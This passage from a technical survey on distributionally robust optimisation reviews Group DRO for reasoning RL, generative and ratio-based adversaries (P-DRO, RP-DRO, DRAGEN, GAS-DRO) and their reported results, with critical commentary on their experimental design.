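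In experiments on a dataset of opinions from around the world, Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-off groups and smaller differences in loss between groups than with non-robust training. They acknowledge that the worst-case objective can reduce average performance, and consider a compromise between worst-case and average performance.

### Difficulty groups in reinforcement learning

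A recent application groups problems by the model's own success rate. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, train models on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Their baseline, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples four answers to each problem, and these answers are the "group" in its name. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

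Their method keeps a running estimate of how often at least one of eight answers to a problem is correct, and sorts the problems into bins by this rate. It then adapts training in one of two ways, which the paper tests separately. Prompt-GDRO keeps a smoothed average loss for each bin and multiplies the training signal from that bin's problems by the exponential of the average, up to a cap. Rollout-GDRO instead changes how many answers the model samples for each bin, while keeping the average at four.

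Moving answers to a hard problem makes it more likely to contribute to the reward part of the update. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, four answers all fail 81% of the time. Their rewards are then equal, so the problem contributes nothing to that part of the update, whatever its weight. With eight answers, all of them fail 66% of the time. Panaganti and colleagues show that, under a simple model of the noise, the best number of answers for a bin is proportional to the square root of its variance. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, that means two and six answers, which reduces the average noise variance by 20% compared with four each.

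The experiments used 14,100 training problems and three sizes of the Qwen3 base model. The table gives the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts, taken from the best checkpoint of each run.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

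The paper's headline gain of 13.13% is relative, equal to 7.4 percentage points. In a smaller study on competition mathematics, single-answer accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% under GRPO, 37.7% with an adversary based on problem classes, and 39.6% with the smoothed version.

These gains are hard to attribute to worst-case training. GRPO's standardised rewards average zero within each problem, so at the start of a policy update the loss that drives the bin weights contains only the penalty for moving away from the base model and does not directly measure difficulty. Most of the weight went to bins 6 to 8, which by the paper's definition hold problems with success rates of 60% to 90%, although a figure caption describes bin 0 as the solved one. Problems also change bins as the model improves, so the set of mixtures changes during training, and a low worst-bin loss does not bound the loss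 on a fixed population of problems. Rollout-GDRO, which reallocates computation and has no adversary over test distributions, performed about as well.

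## A generative model as the adversary

A mixture set protects only groups that someone has defined, while a KL ball lets the adversary single out any example, including a mislabelled one. Michel and colleagues looked for something in between. Their method, parametric DRO (P-DRO), represents the adversary as a neural generative model q_ψ, a network with parameters ψ that assigns a probability to every pair of input x and label y. The training problem is

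min over θ of max over ψ of E_{q_ψ}[ℓ(x, y; θ)], subject to KL(q_ψ||p) ≤ κ.

The uncertainty set now contains only the distributions in the KL ball that the network can represent. The experiments use text because language models already assign useful probabilities to sentences. If the model raises the probability of one kind of sentence, all training sentences of that kind gain weight, and nobody has to define the kind beforehand.

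The direct method updates both players at once, using gradient descent on the loss for θ and gradient ascent for ψ. No theorem guarantees that this converges for neural networks, or even that the game has an equilibrium. Michel and colleagues found this method unstable and replaced several parts of the problem with approximations.

### Weights in place of generated text

P-DRO rewrites the expected loss under q_ψ as E_p[(q_ψ/p)ℓ], so that the classifier trains on real examples with weights q_ψ/p. If the classifier trained on sentences sampled from q_ψ instead, a poor q_ψ would produce nonsense or wrong labels, and the classifier would have no other data to learn from.

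Because the density p is unknown, P-DRO replaces it with q_ψ0, the same network after maximum-likelihood training on the unweighted data. Each example's weight is q_ψ(x, y)/q_ψ0(x, y). The adversary starts at ψ0, where every weight is 1, so the first training step is an ERM step.

This keeps the training data valid, but the generator can no longer contribute new examples. The weights are guaranteed to average 1 only if q_ψ0 equals p. Otherwise, the total weight can drift, which changes the size of the classifier's steps as well as their direction.

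Long texts add a further problem, because a sentence's probability is a product over its tokens. If the adversary raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a sentence of 20 tokens gets a weight of 7.4 and one of 40 tokens a weight of 55. (A successor described in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* learns the weights directly.)

### The adversary's step as maximum likelihood

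Keeping a large network inside a KL ball would require a difficult projection after every step. P-DRO instead fixes a temperature τ and penalises the divergence. If q_ψ0 matches p, the identity from the section on the KL ball gives

E_{q_ψ}[ℓ] − τ KL(q_ψ||p) = τ log Z − τ KL(q_ψ||q*), with q* = p·exp(ℓ/τ)/Z.

The best adversary is the one closest to q*, the exponential tilt of the training distribution. Because the temperature is fixed, the KL limit κ is no longer enforced.

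Minimising KL(q_ψ||q*) requires samples from q_ψ, which give very noisy gradients, and again the unknown density p. P-DRO minimises KL(q*||q_ψ) instead. Apart from a constant, this equals

−(1/Z) E_p[exp(ℓ/τ) log q_ψ(x, y)].

The adversary is a language model trained with the usual objective, except that each example is weighted in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the classifier's loss on that example. The classifier computes its loss on a batch, the language model trains with more weight on the high-loss sentences, and the change in each sentence's probability sets its weight in the classifier's training loss.

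Minimising the KL divergence in either direction gives the same solution if the network can represent q*, but the solutions can differ greatly if it can't. For example, if 70% of q* lies close to 0 and 30% close to 10, and the adversary is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, minimising KL(q_ψ||q*) centres the adversary near 0. Minimising KL(q*||q_ψ) centres it at 3, where there are no data. Michel and colleagues call reversing the divergence a rather crude approximation. The reversed objective also means that the adversary no longer maximises the classifier's loss, so the weighted loss during training is not a bound on the worst case.

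P-DRO averages the remaining quantity, the normaliser Z, over the last k batches. An error in Z scales the adversary's whole step but leaves the relative weights within the batch unchanged. A larger k reduces batch bias but includes more outdated losses.

### A smoothed version of the exact tilt

After these changes, the adversary learns to approximate a distribution that Hu and Hong's formula gives exactly. A network that memorised the probability of every training sentence would reproduce the exponential tilt and offer no more protection than the ordinary KL ball, so any advantage over the ball must come from limits on what the network can represent.

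The earlier three-group example shows how this can help. Suppose the network can tell majority inputs from minority inputs but cannot recognise mislabelled examples, which are equally common in both. Maximum likelihood then gives each kind of input a total probability equal to its share of the tilted data. Every example of a given kind gets the same weight, which is the average of exp(ℓ/τ) over that kind, divided by Z. The table uses τ = 1.

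| Distribution | Majority | Minority | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Exact tilt | 24.6% | 10.6% | 64.7% |
| Tilt smoothed by the network | 78.4% | 16.6% | 5.0% |

The minority gains more weight than under the exact tilt, and the mislabelled examples gain none. Neither effect is guaranteed. P-DRO's language model also takes the label as input, so a capable network can learn that a negative label on an enthusiastic review is a typical labelling error and give such reviews more weight.

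A low temperature can also remove the benefit. As τ falls, the mislabelled examples dominate the average for both kinds of input. Because they are equally common in both, all the weights return to 1 and training becomes ERM.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Training usually stops when the average validation loss stops falling, but this rule favours models that perform poorly on small groups. P-DRO needs the worst-case validation loss instead, and computing it from scratch would require training a new adversary against every saved version of the classifier.

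Michel and colleagues reuse the adversaries from training to choose a classifier. They save one adversary at each checkpoint and compute every candidate classifier's weighted validation loss under all of them. A candidate's score is the highest of these losses, and they choose the candidate with the lowest score. To compare two settings, such as two learning rates, they pool the adversaries from both runs.

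Since the temperature penalty does not enforce a radius, they first discard any adversary with an estimated KL divergence above log 10. A reweighting within this radius can put all its weight on any 10% of the validation data. Cut-offs between log 5 and log 20 also seemed to work in their tests.

A greedy version stores only the best classifier so far and the current one, along with each adversary's weights on the validation examples. For 50 adversaries and 1,000 examples, these weights are 50,000 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of 50 networks.

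The score covers only weaknesses exposed by the saved adversaries, so it can understate the worst case. The cut-off is also flawed because it doesn't require the weights to average 1. An adversary that gives every validation example a weight of 2 has an estimated divergence of 2 log 2, or 1.39, and passes the cut-off. It doubles every candidate's average loss. The doubled losses may exceed those under all the other adversaries, in which case the rule just selects the candidate with the lowest average loss.

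### Tests with a known answer

Michel and colleagues first tested the adversary's objective on a problem small enough to solve directly. The data are 10,000 two-dimensional points from two normally distributed domains, one 50 times as common as the other. The boundary between classes differs between the domains, and a logistic regression cannot fit both. The adversary is a Gaussian in which only the mean can change, so the logarithm of each weight is a linear function of the point's position. The table gives means over ten runs, with standard deviations for the worst domain.

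| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.66% | 49.75% ± 0.05 |
| Direct game, no constraint | 49.97% | 49.85% ± 0.10 |
| Direct game with KL constraint | 76.63% | 58.41% ± 9.25 |
| Fixed temperature and reversed KL | 76.97% | 64.32% ± 1.31 |

Without a constraint, training always diverged. The full method improved on the constrained game mainly by making the runs consistent. The experiment changes the penalty and the direction of the KL divergence together, so it does not separate their effects.

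A second test used BiasedSST, a dataset of short film reviews labelled positive or negative. In the training set, 95% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones begin with "so ,", which does not change their meaning. A classifier that uses only this prefix is right 95% of the time, but it is always wrong on two small groups, positive reviews with the prefix and negative reviews without it.

The classifier was a small recurrent network, and the adversary was a six-layer transformer trained first on Wikipedia text and then on the reviews. Accuracies are means over five runs, and average accuracy is weighted to match the training data.

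| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.15% ± 0.97 | 95.09% |
| Topic CVaR | 5.18% ± 1.46 | 95.00% |
| KL ball, solved within each batch | 28.11% ± 2.16 | 92.45% |
| P-DRO | 34.98% ± 9.39 | 84.21% |
| Group DRO with known groups | 67.71% ± 3.03 | 77.91% |

ERM evidently learned to use the prefix. Topic CVaR did little better, probably because one added word hardly changes a review's topics. P-DRO had the best worst-group accuracy among methods without group labels, but its accuracy was only about half that of Group DRO.

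P-DRO's advantage over the KL ball is less clear. The KL ball raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by less than 3. P-DRO raised worst-group accuracy by another 7 points but lowered average accuracy by 8 more, and the standard deviation between its runs was larger than the 7-point gain.

The comparison also puts the KL ball at a disadvantage. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, each small group makes up 2.5% of the data, so about a fifth of batches of 64 contain no example from a given small group. The available radii were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, but in a batch of 64, any radius above log 64 (about 4.16) puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss. The KL ball might have done better with a running normaliser and a radius between 1 and 4.

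A weaker adversary did at least as well. When Michel and colleagues replaced the transformer with a one-layer recurrent network, perplexity on the reviews rose from 49.8 to 227.0, but worst-group accuracy also rose, from 34.98% to 43.68%. This fits the view that smoothing matters more than an accurate model of the text, but does not establish it, because the search covered different settings for the two adversaries and the results varied too much between runs.

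The adversary's learning rate affected worst-group accuracy more than its temperature did. When early stopping used known validation groups, worst-group validation accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 50.9% for temperatures from 0.1 to 0.001. Dividing the learning rate by ten lowered it from 50.4% to 45.1%, and multiplying it by ten lowered it to 38.7%. At such low temperatures the target distribution is very concentrated, so the learning rate largely determines how far the adversary moves towards it. The uncertainty set used in practice therefore depends partly on the training schedule.

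The stopping rule had an even larger effect. The next table shows worst-group validation accuracy for one P-DRO setting under five rules.

| Rule for choosing when to stop | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0.00% |
| Saved adversaries | 25.22% |
| Saved adversaries below the KL cut-off | 31.30% |
| Greedy version with the cut-off | 32.17% |
| Known groups | 50.95% |

Stopping at the lowest average error selected models that relied entirely on the prefix. The saved adversaries recovered about 60% of the accuracy available with known groups. The text gives k = 5 for this experiment, but the last two figures match the appendix's results for k = 10. For k = 5, the appendix reports 44.74% with the greedy rule and 50.43% with known groups, a much smaller gap.

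The rule made less difference when used to choose between settings. The models it selected had a worst-group accuracy of 35.65%, compared with 31.03% for models selected by average error and 38.26% for models selected using known groups. Without the cut-off, selection with the saved adversaries gave 28.62%, which is lower than selection by average error.

### Toxic language and unknown dialects

The more realistic test used tweets. Earlier research had found that toxicity labels correlate with features of dialects spoken by minorities, and that classifiers amplify the correlation. Michel and colleagues used two datasets, DWMW17 (about 25,000 tweets in three classes) and FDCL18 (about 100,000 in four). A dialect classifier sorted the tweets into four varieties of English: White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other. Each combination of dialect and class formed a group, which gave 12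 groups in DWMW17 and 16 in FDCL18. For testing, the researchers merged groups with fewer than 100 tweets.

The classifier for DWMW17 was the small recurrent network, and the one for FDCL18 was BERT, a large pretrained language model. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, first without group labels and then with group labels on the validation data for choosing when to stop training and which settings to use. Group DRO also had group labels for the training data.

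| Method | DWMW17, no labels | DWMW17, validation labels | FDCL18, no labels | FDCL18, validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.19% | 53.15% | 19.57% | 34.07% |
| Topic CVaR | 45.26% | 52.02% | 16.48% | 34.82% |
| KL ball, solved within each batch | 54.13% | 49.41% | 17.54% | 43.13% |
| P-DRO | 69.06% | 63.05% | 30.25% | 47.61% |
| Group DRO | – | 74.50% | – | 55.23% |

On DWMW17 without labels, P-DRO improved the worst group by 16 points and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 69.69% compared with 69.44% for ERM. This is its strongest result. (The averages are probably not plain averages over tweets, since 76% of the dataset belongs to one class and a constant answer would score about that much.)

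On FDCL18, better model selection improved worst-group accuracy more than P-DRO did. Using group labels in the validation set to choose the model raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 19.57% to 34.07%, above the 30.25% P-DRO reached without them. The labels helped the KL ball even more, cutting P-DRO's lead over it from 13 points to 4. The KL ball's poor result without labels therefore came largely from choosing the wrong model. On DWMW17, however, the labels lowered P-DRO's result by 6 points, which suggests that accuracy on the smaller validation groups was a noisy basis for choosing a model.

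### Searching among generated environments

P-DRO only reweights its training data, so it offers no guarantee against a support shift. A robot that has to grasp unfamiliar objects needs training examples that the dataset lacks. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) introduces DRAGEN for this purpose. DRAGEN places a Wasserstein ball in the latent space of an autoencoder, which compresses each object or image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and learns to reconstruct the original from it. Small changes to the code tend to give realistic variations, such as a mug with a narrower opening.

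The robot's cost comes from a simulator with no gradients, so a second network learns to predict the cost from the latent code. The method limits how fast this prediction can change across the latent space, which keeps environments with very different costs apart. Gradient ascent then moves existing codes towards a higher predicted cost, with a penalty on distance. The decoder turns the new codes into environments, and the robot trains on the enlarged dataset. In practice, the ascent stops when the predicted cost has risen by 20% of its range, so no fixed radius applies.

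Ren and Majumdar tested three policies per method on a real robot arm with 40 household objects. DRAGEN policies succeeded on 95% to 97.5% of the objects, domain randomisation (training on randomly assembled shapes) on 90%, and training without extra objects on 82.5% to 85%. DRAGEN's lead over domain randomisation was therefore only two or three objects. They compared DRAGEN with ways of adding training data, not with other forms of DRO. In a simulated pendulum task, random changes to the latent codes helped less than the adversarial search, so the gain did not come from the autoencoder alone.

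Newer methods learn a transport map that moves a whole distribution at once. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) trains such a map together with the decision model. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) treats the inner maximisation as a way to construct informative worst-case samples, whereas most DRO work focuses on the worst-case value.

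### Bounding a generator by its reconstruction loss

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) defines the uncertainty set through the generator's training loss. Its method, GAS-DRO, works with two kinds of generator. A diffusion model adds noise to training examples in many small steps and learns to undo them, so it can turn pure noise into new examples. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose latent codes follow a known distribution, so one can draw new codes at random.

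Let J(ψ) be the generator's reconstruction loss, which measures how well it recovers the training data. The adversary solves

max over ψ of E_{q_ψ}[ℓ], subject to J(ψ) ≤ ε.

The constraint has a link to KL because

KL(p||q_ψ) = −E_p[log q_ψ] − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of p. Training a diffusion model or a VAE minimises an upper bound on −E_p[log q_ψ]. It follows that

KL(p||q_ψ) ≤ J(ψ) + R + C,

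where R and C do not depend on the parameters the adversary changes. This is the reverse of the divergence in P-DRO, so the adversary may put probability on points outside the training support.

The bound does not give a usable radius because C contains −H(p), which is unknown for real data, and the scale of J depends on the data and the generator. Wen and Yang chose ε = 0.015 for their forecasting task and ε = 65 for images of digits, but these values do not show which set is larger. The bound also works in one direction only, since a distribution can be close to p and still lie outside the set because the generator reconstructs the training data poorly.

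A reverse-KL ball lets the adversary move some of the probability anywhere, so the data it generates can be unrealistic even when the divergence is small. Whether it generates plausible examples depends on the network and its training.

### Training the generator to find high losses

GAS-DRO converts the constraint into a penalty with a multiplier μ that changes during training, whereas P-DRO fixes its temperature. The generator maximises E_{q_ψ}[ℓ] − μJ(ψ), and training repeats these steps:

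1. Generate examples and compute the predictor's loss on each.
2. Change the generator so that examples with a high loss become more probable, while the penalty μJ(ψ) discourages poor reconstruction.
3. Raise μ if J(ψ) is above ε, and lower it otherwise.
4. After several rounds, generate a new dataset and train the predictor on it.

The second step needs the gradient of an average over the generator's own samples. Reinforcement learning has a standard formula for this, the policy gradient:

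∇ E_{q_ψ}[ℓ] = E_{q_ψ}[ℓ ∇ log q_ψ].

The exact probability of a finished example is hard to compute for a diffusion model, so the method uses the probability of the whole denoising path that produced it. This probability is a product of Gaussian terms, one per step, so its logarithm is a sum of squared errors.

The experiments use proximal policy optimisation, which limits large updates. It calculates the ratio of each path's probability to its probability under the original generator, and raising this ratio above 1.4 does not improve the objective. To save computation, the forecasting experiment changed only the last 15 of 500 denoising steps. Clipping the ratio and fixing the other steps restrict the adversary in addition to ε, so the set searched is smaller than the one in the definition.

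Wen and Yang prove that the error of the inner maximisation falls like 1/√K after K updates of μ, assuming that the generator exactly maximises the penalised objective at every update. This exact maximisation is the hardest part of the computation. For a neural network the problem is non-concave, and a few policy-gradient steps don't solve it.

### Results on electricity data

In the main experiment, all methods use the same small recurrent model to predict the carbon intensity of electricity (emissions per kilowatt-hour) from its recent values. Each generated sequence includes the next value, which serves as the prediction target. The training set has 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets have 312 sequences each, from California in 2021 and 2022 and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom in 2021 to 2024.

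| Method | Average squared error | Worst test set | Training time (s) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary training with generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 | 0.4 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 | 0.4 |
| KL-DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 | 0.4 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 | 11.6 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 | 0.4 |
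| GAS-DRO, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 | 12.2 |
| GAS-DRO, VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 | 5.8 |

With the diffusion model, GAS-DRO had the lowest error of the compared methods on every test set. Adding data from an ordinary diffusion model, without an adversary, closed 62% of the gap between ordinary training and GAS-DRO (second row). This approach also beat KL-DRO and came close to P-DRO, and it took a small fraction of P-DRO's training time.

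The adversarial search accounts for the remaining 38%, but it takes a lot of compute. GAS-DRO with a diffusion model took nearly 13 times as long to train as KL-DRO and used about 29 times as much GPU memory, on a training set of only 438 sequences. The VAE version looks like the better choice, with almost the same average error, a lower worst-case error and about a quarter of the training time. Prediction takes the same amount of compute for every method, because the generator is not needed after training.

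Wen and Yang ran and tuned all the baselines themselves, which calls for some caution. They chose settings by average performance on validation datasets but do not explain how those datasets relate to the test regions. If the validation data came from the test regions, every method was tuned using information about the shift. They also report no measure of variation between runs.

Some baselines may have performed worse than they could have. For P-DRO, Wen and Yang replaced the language model with a diffusion model, although P-DRO's weights require a ratio of probabilities that a diffusion model does not readily provide. They list two budgets for DRAGEN, 4 and 2, and none for KL-DRO, so one of the two is probably meant for KL-DRO. A KL radius of 4 would let the adversary concentrate on about 8 of the 438 sequences.

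A smaller test on handwritten digits compared the methods more directly because GAS-DRO and DRAGEN used the same VAE design. The classifiers trained on 4,096 images from one collection. On digits from another collection, GAS-DRO reached 71.8% accuracy, Wasserstein DRO 65.5%, DRAGEN 64.1%, KL-DRO 63.9% and ordinary training 60.2%. On new digits from the original collection, GAS-DRO scored 85.3%, slightly below ordinary training and KL-DRO. The classifier had only eight hidden units, so the results may not hold for larger networks.

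### When only samples are available

P-DRO needs probabilities from its generator, and GAS-DRO needs a reconstruction loss on training data, so neither works with a commercial or older generator that returns only samples. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also object that a reconstruction loss averages over all contexts, which is a problem when each decision depends on a particular context, such as the conditions on a given day. If the loss rises by 1 in 1% of contexts, the average rises by only 0.01, which is within the budget of 0.015 in the electricity experiment. The generator could then be badly wrong in the context where someone has to decide.

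In the current context, their alternative compares samples from the existing generator with samples from the adversary, a second generator network that the method can train. The adversary must keep the Sinkhorn divergence between the two sets of samples below a radius ρ. This divergence is the smoothed transport cost of Sinkhorn DRO, corrected to be zero for identical distributions. For two sets of M samples, it differs from the squared type-2 Wasserstein distance by at most the smoothing strength times log M.

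The constraint applies to the generated outcomes themselves, so it limits how much the expected loss can change when the loss varies smoothly with the outcome. The adversary's network gives the outcomes their structure, for example by generating only trajectories of a learned form. Zhang and colleagues report 60% less regret in inventory decisions for rare contexts and 50% fewer collisions in a navigation task, compared with decisions based on the original generator alone. Training the adversary is still a non-concave problem, so it may not find the worst distribution within the radius.

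## A network that assigns weights as the adversary

P-DRO trains a language model to obtain one number per example, the likelihood ratio that weights the example in the classifier's loss. Michel and colleagues suggested at the end of the P-DRO paper that a network could learn this ratio directly when no suitable generator exists. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) developed the idea into ratio-based P-DRO (RP-DRO) in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*.

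### From a distribution to its weights

For any q in a KL ball, the expected loss is E_q[ℓ] = E_p[rℓ] and the divergence is KL(q||p) = E_p[r log r], where r = q/p is the likelihood ratio. A non-negative function r is the ratio for some distribution q exactly when E_p[r] = 1, because this average is the total probability under q. The game therefore becomes

min over θ of max over ψ of E_p[r_ψ ℓ], subject to E_p[r_ψ] = 1 and E_p[r_ψ log r_ψ] ≤ κ.

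The unknown density p now appears only in averages, which the training examples can estimate. The adversary no longer has to be a density model and can be any network that takes x and y and returns a number, including one with a classifier architecture. This matters most for images, where Michel and colleagues found generative models that compute exact probabilities too slow for P-DRO. It also saves computation on text, because a language model must compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary at every position.

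Like every reweighting method, RP-DRO cannot add new support, whatever the architecture.

### Weights within a batch

The adversary gives each example a score f_ψ(x, y), and r is proportional to exp(f_ψ). Exact normalisation would mean running the adversary on the whole training set at every step. RP-DRO normalises within each batch of n examples instead:

w_i = exp(f_i) / Σⱼ exp(f_j).

Both players then use the objective

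Σᵢ w_i ℓ_i − τ Σᵢ w_i log w_i.

Since r_i = n·w_i, the second sum equals the batch's KL divergence minus log n, a constant that does not affect training. At each step, the classifier descends the gradient of the weighted loss and the adversary simultaneously ascends the gradient of the objective. The temperature τ is the only extra setting to tune.

Suppose a batch of four examples has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, and the adversary's scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1.1. The weights are about 1/6 for each easy example and 1/2 for the hard one, which raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.80. At τ = 0.1 the KL penalty is only 0.014, so raising the last score further would increase the adversary's objective.

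If the adversary could set each example's score independently, its optimal weights would be the KL tilt computed within the batch, with w_i proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ). RP-DRO's weights can differ from these only because one network must produce all the scores and because training stops before reaching the maximum.

In a batch of one, the weight is 1 whatever the score, so the adversary gets no gradient and the classifier takes an ERM step. Larger batches still have the bias described in the section on mini-batches. On BiasedSST with τ = 0.1, mean worst-group accuracy over three runs was 37.5% with batches of 4, 41.7% with 16, 44.2% with 64 and 42.3% with 128. The standard deviations at the two largest sizes are about 7 and 8 points, so the differences above 16 mean little.

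The alternative, self-normalisation, leaves r_i = exp(f_i) and subtracts the penalty

β × (log of the batch average of r)².

If β is too small, the adversary can raise the objective by increasing every weight. As β grows, the average weight in every batch must approach 1. Swapping one example in a batch for another changes that average unless both have the same weight, so all weights approach 1 and training becomes ERM. In the paper's comparison, the best β gave slightly lower worst-group accuracy than batch normalisation, but the two were level when early stopping used known validation groups.

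### Results on text and images

Michel and colleagues used an adversary with the same architecture as the classifier on three datasets and a smaller adversary on FDCL18. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs. Group DRO had access to the true group labels, but the other methods had none, even for validation.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ERM | KL ball, within batches | RP-DRO | Group DRO |
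|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedSST | Worst group | 2.15 ± 0.97 | 28.11 ± 2.16 | 50.70 ± 7.33 | 67.71 ± 3.03 |
| | Average | 95.09 ± 0.16 | 92.45 ± 1.55 | 86.60 ± 2.96 | 77.91 ± 4.49 |
| FDCL18 | Worst group | 19.57 ± 7.00 | 17.54 ± 6.41 | 53.52 ± 1.66 | 55.23 ± 3.97 |
| | Average | 81.56 ± 0.26 | 81.20 ± 0.11 | 76.62 ± 1.43 | 72.43 ± 2.61 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 68.32 ± 2.02 | 72.21 ± 0.95 | 73.49 ± 3.01 | 85.60 ± 0.95 |
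| | Average | 89.23 ± 0.36 | 90.54 ± 0.72 | 90.15 ± 0.74 | 89.12 ± 1.20 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 40.33 ± 2.29 | 43.33 ± 3.58 | 55.78 ± 9.15 | 89.22 ± 0.90 |
| | Average | 95.89 ± 0.05 | 95.72 ± 0.10 | 93.10 ± 3.87 | 92.59 ± 0.40 |

RP-DRO closes 95% of the worst-group gap between ERM and Group DRO on the tweets and 74% on the film reviews, but only about 30% on each image dataset. On Waterbirds its lead over the KL ball is 1.3 points, well within the spread between runs. On CelebA the lead is 12 points, though RP-DRO's results there vary by 9 points. CVaR does worse than ERM on the worst group in every dataset except BiasedSST.

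RP-DRO also beats P-DRO's worst-group accuracy by 16 points on the reviews and 23 on the tweets. Some of this gain may come from RP-DRO's stopping rule, which compares saved classifiers by weighted error rate instead of weighted loss because early tests on BiasedSST favoured the change. The P-DRO figures come from the 2021 paper and predate this change. Choosing P-DRO's model with known validation groups raised its worst-group accuracy on the tweets by 17 points, so model selection matters a lot there.

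The size of the gain over ERM is also uncertain. The paper's batch-size study lists ERM's worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST as 32.97%, against 2.15% in the main results, without explanation. ERM's average accuracy is also lower in that study, at 92.42%, which would fit a different stopping rule. Against the 32.97% baseline, RP-DRO's lead at the same batch size is 11 points instead of 49.

### Why a network might pass over wrong labels

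A network that changes its score for one example also changes its scores for similar ones. If the score can change by at most L per unit of distance between examples, the weights of two examples at distance d differ by a factor of at most exp(Ld). With L = 2 and d = 0.5, this factor is 2.7. By contrast, under the exact tilt at τ = 0.1, an example whose loss is 1 higher than its neighbour's gets 22,000 times the neighbour's weight.

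The network therefore gives little extra weight to an isolated wrong label among correctly labelled neighbours, but it can give a lot to a region where most examples have a high loss. Its architecture implicitly defines an uncertainty set, which consists of the distributions p·exp(f)/Z for which the network can represent f. *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) recommends shallow or regularised networks for this reason and describes the exact tilt as the case of infinite capacity.

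The argument has the same weakness as it does for P-DRO. The adversary also takes the label as input, so a capable network could learn to recognise mislabelled reviews.

Michel and colleagues tested robustness to noise by replacing a growing share of BiasedSST's training labels with random ones. With 10% of the labels replaced, average accuracy fell from about 85% to 65% for the KL, chi-squared and CVaR methods, but by about 5 points for RP-DRO. With 50% replaced, every method was at chance. The test used one setting per method, and the KL ball had a radius of 1, which lets the adversary put 69% of the weight on a group with 10% of the data. The KL method would probably have lost less accuracy with a smaller radius.

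They also looked at the tenth of validation examples to which RP-DRO gave the highest weights after one epoch. Positive reviews with the misleading prefix, one of the two rare groups, made up 26% of this tenth, compared with 9.19% of the tenth with the highest losses. The group is 2.5% of the training data, so if the validation set has similar proportions, RP-DRO's top tenth would contain nearly all of the group's examples.

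That comparison leaves out the other rare group, negative reviews without the prefix. Six of the ten highest-loss examples listed in the paper come from groups that robust training should protect, five from this group and one from the first. All ten of RP-DRO's top examples come from the first group. The learned weights picked out one pattern very cleanly, but high loss was better at identifying rare examples than one would infer from the 9.19% alone.

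### Small networks or slow ones?

An adversary as large as the classifier could in principle approximate the exact tilt. Michel and colleagues suggest that simultaneous updates prevent this, because the classifier changes before the adversary catches up.

One experiment tested the effect of extra adversary steps in a toy problem with a linear classifier and two domains, one of them rare. The adversary was either linear or a network with two or four hidden units. Worst-domain accuracy fell as the adversary took more steps per classifier step, and it fell most for the largest adversary. Training did not converge with 100 adversary steps per classifier step.

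With a linear adversary, the problem is convex for the classifier and concave for the adversary, so solving the inner maximisation more accurately should be harmless, but it still made training unstable. Slow updates therefore help even when the adversary has almost no capacity to memorise anything, probably because a fast adversary can shift the weight from one domain to the other before the classifier settles.

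For deep networks, *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) treats P-DRO, under suitable regularisation, as a "hidden" convex-concave game, meaning one that is convex-concave in the networks' outputs but not in their parameters. RP-DRO's objective has a similar form, since it is concave in the weights and, for the usual losses, convex in the classifier's outputs. Convergence is therefore plausible, but not guaranteed for the training used in the experiments.

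Outliers are a separate source of instability. Zhai and colleagues found that loss-based reweighting became stable when they removed outliers from a dataset, and unstable again when they added new outliers to the cleaned data.

Castanet and colleagues reused RP-DRO's weighting in a setting where the data change constantly. Their agent explores mazes, or moves a robot arm between walls, and sees only images. An autoencoder learns to compress these images, and the adversary gives more weight to those it represents poorly, which tend to show places the agent has rarely visited. The exact tilt corresponds to an older method, Skew-Fit. Over six runs per environment, learned weights let the agent reach more test goals and made training more stable. The adversary had an architecture similar to the autoencoder's encoder but a much lower learning rate, so slow learning explains these results better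 than small size does.

### Making the capacity limit explicit

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti et al., 2020), which predates P-DRO, introduced a method that deliberately restricts the adversary. The adversary outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each example, and the method rescales this to a weight of at least 1, so no example drops out of training. A linear adversary worked best on the paper's three small datasets. The results are reported as AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The worst group's AUC rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on census incomes and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law-school data, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on data about reoffending.

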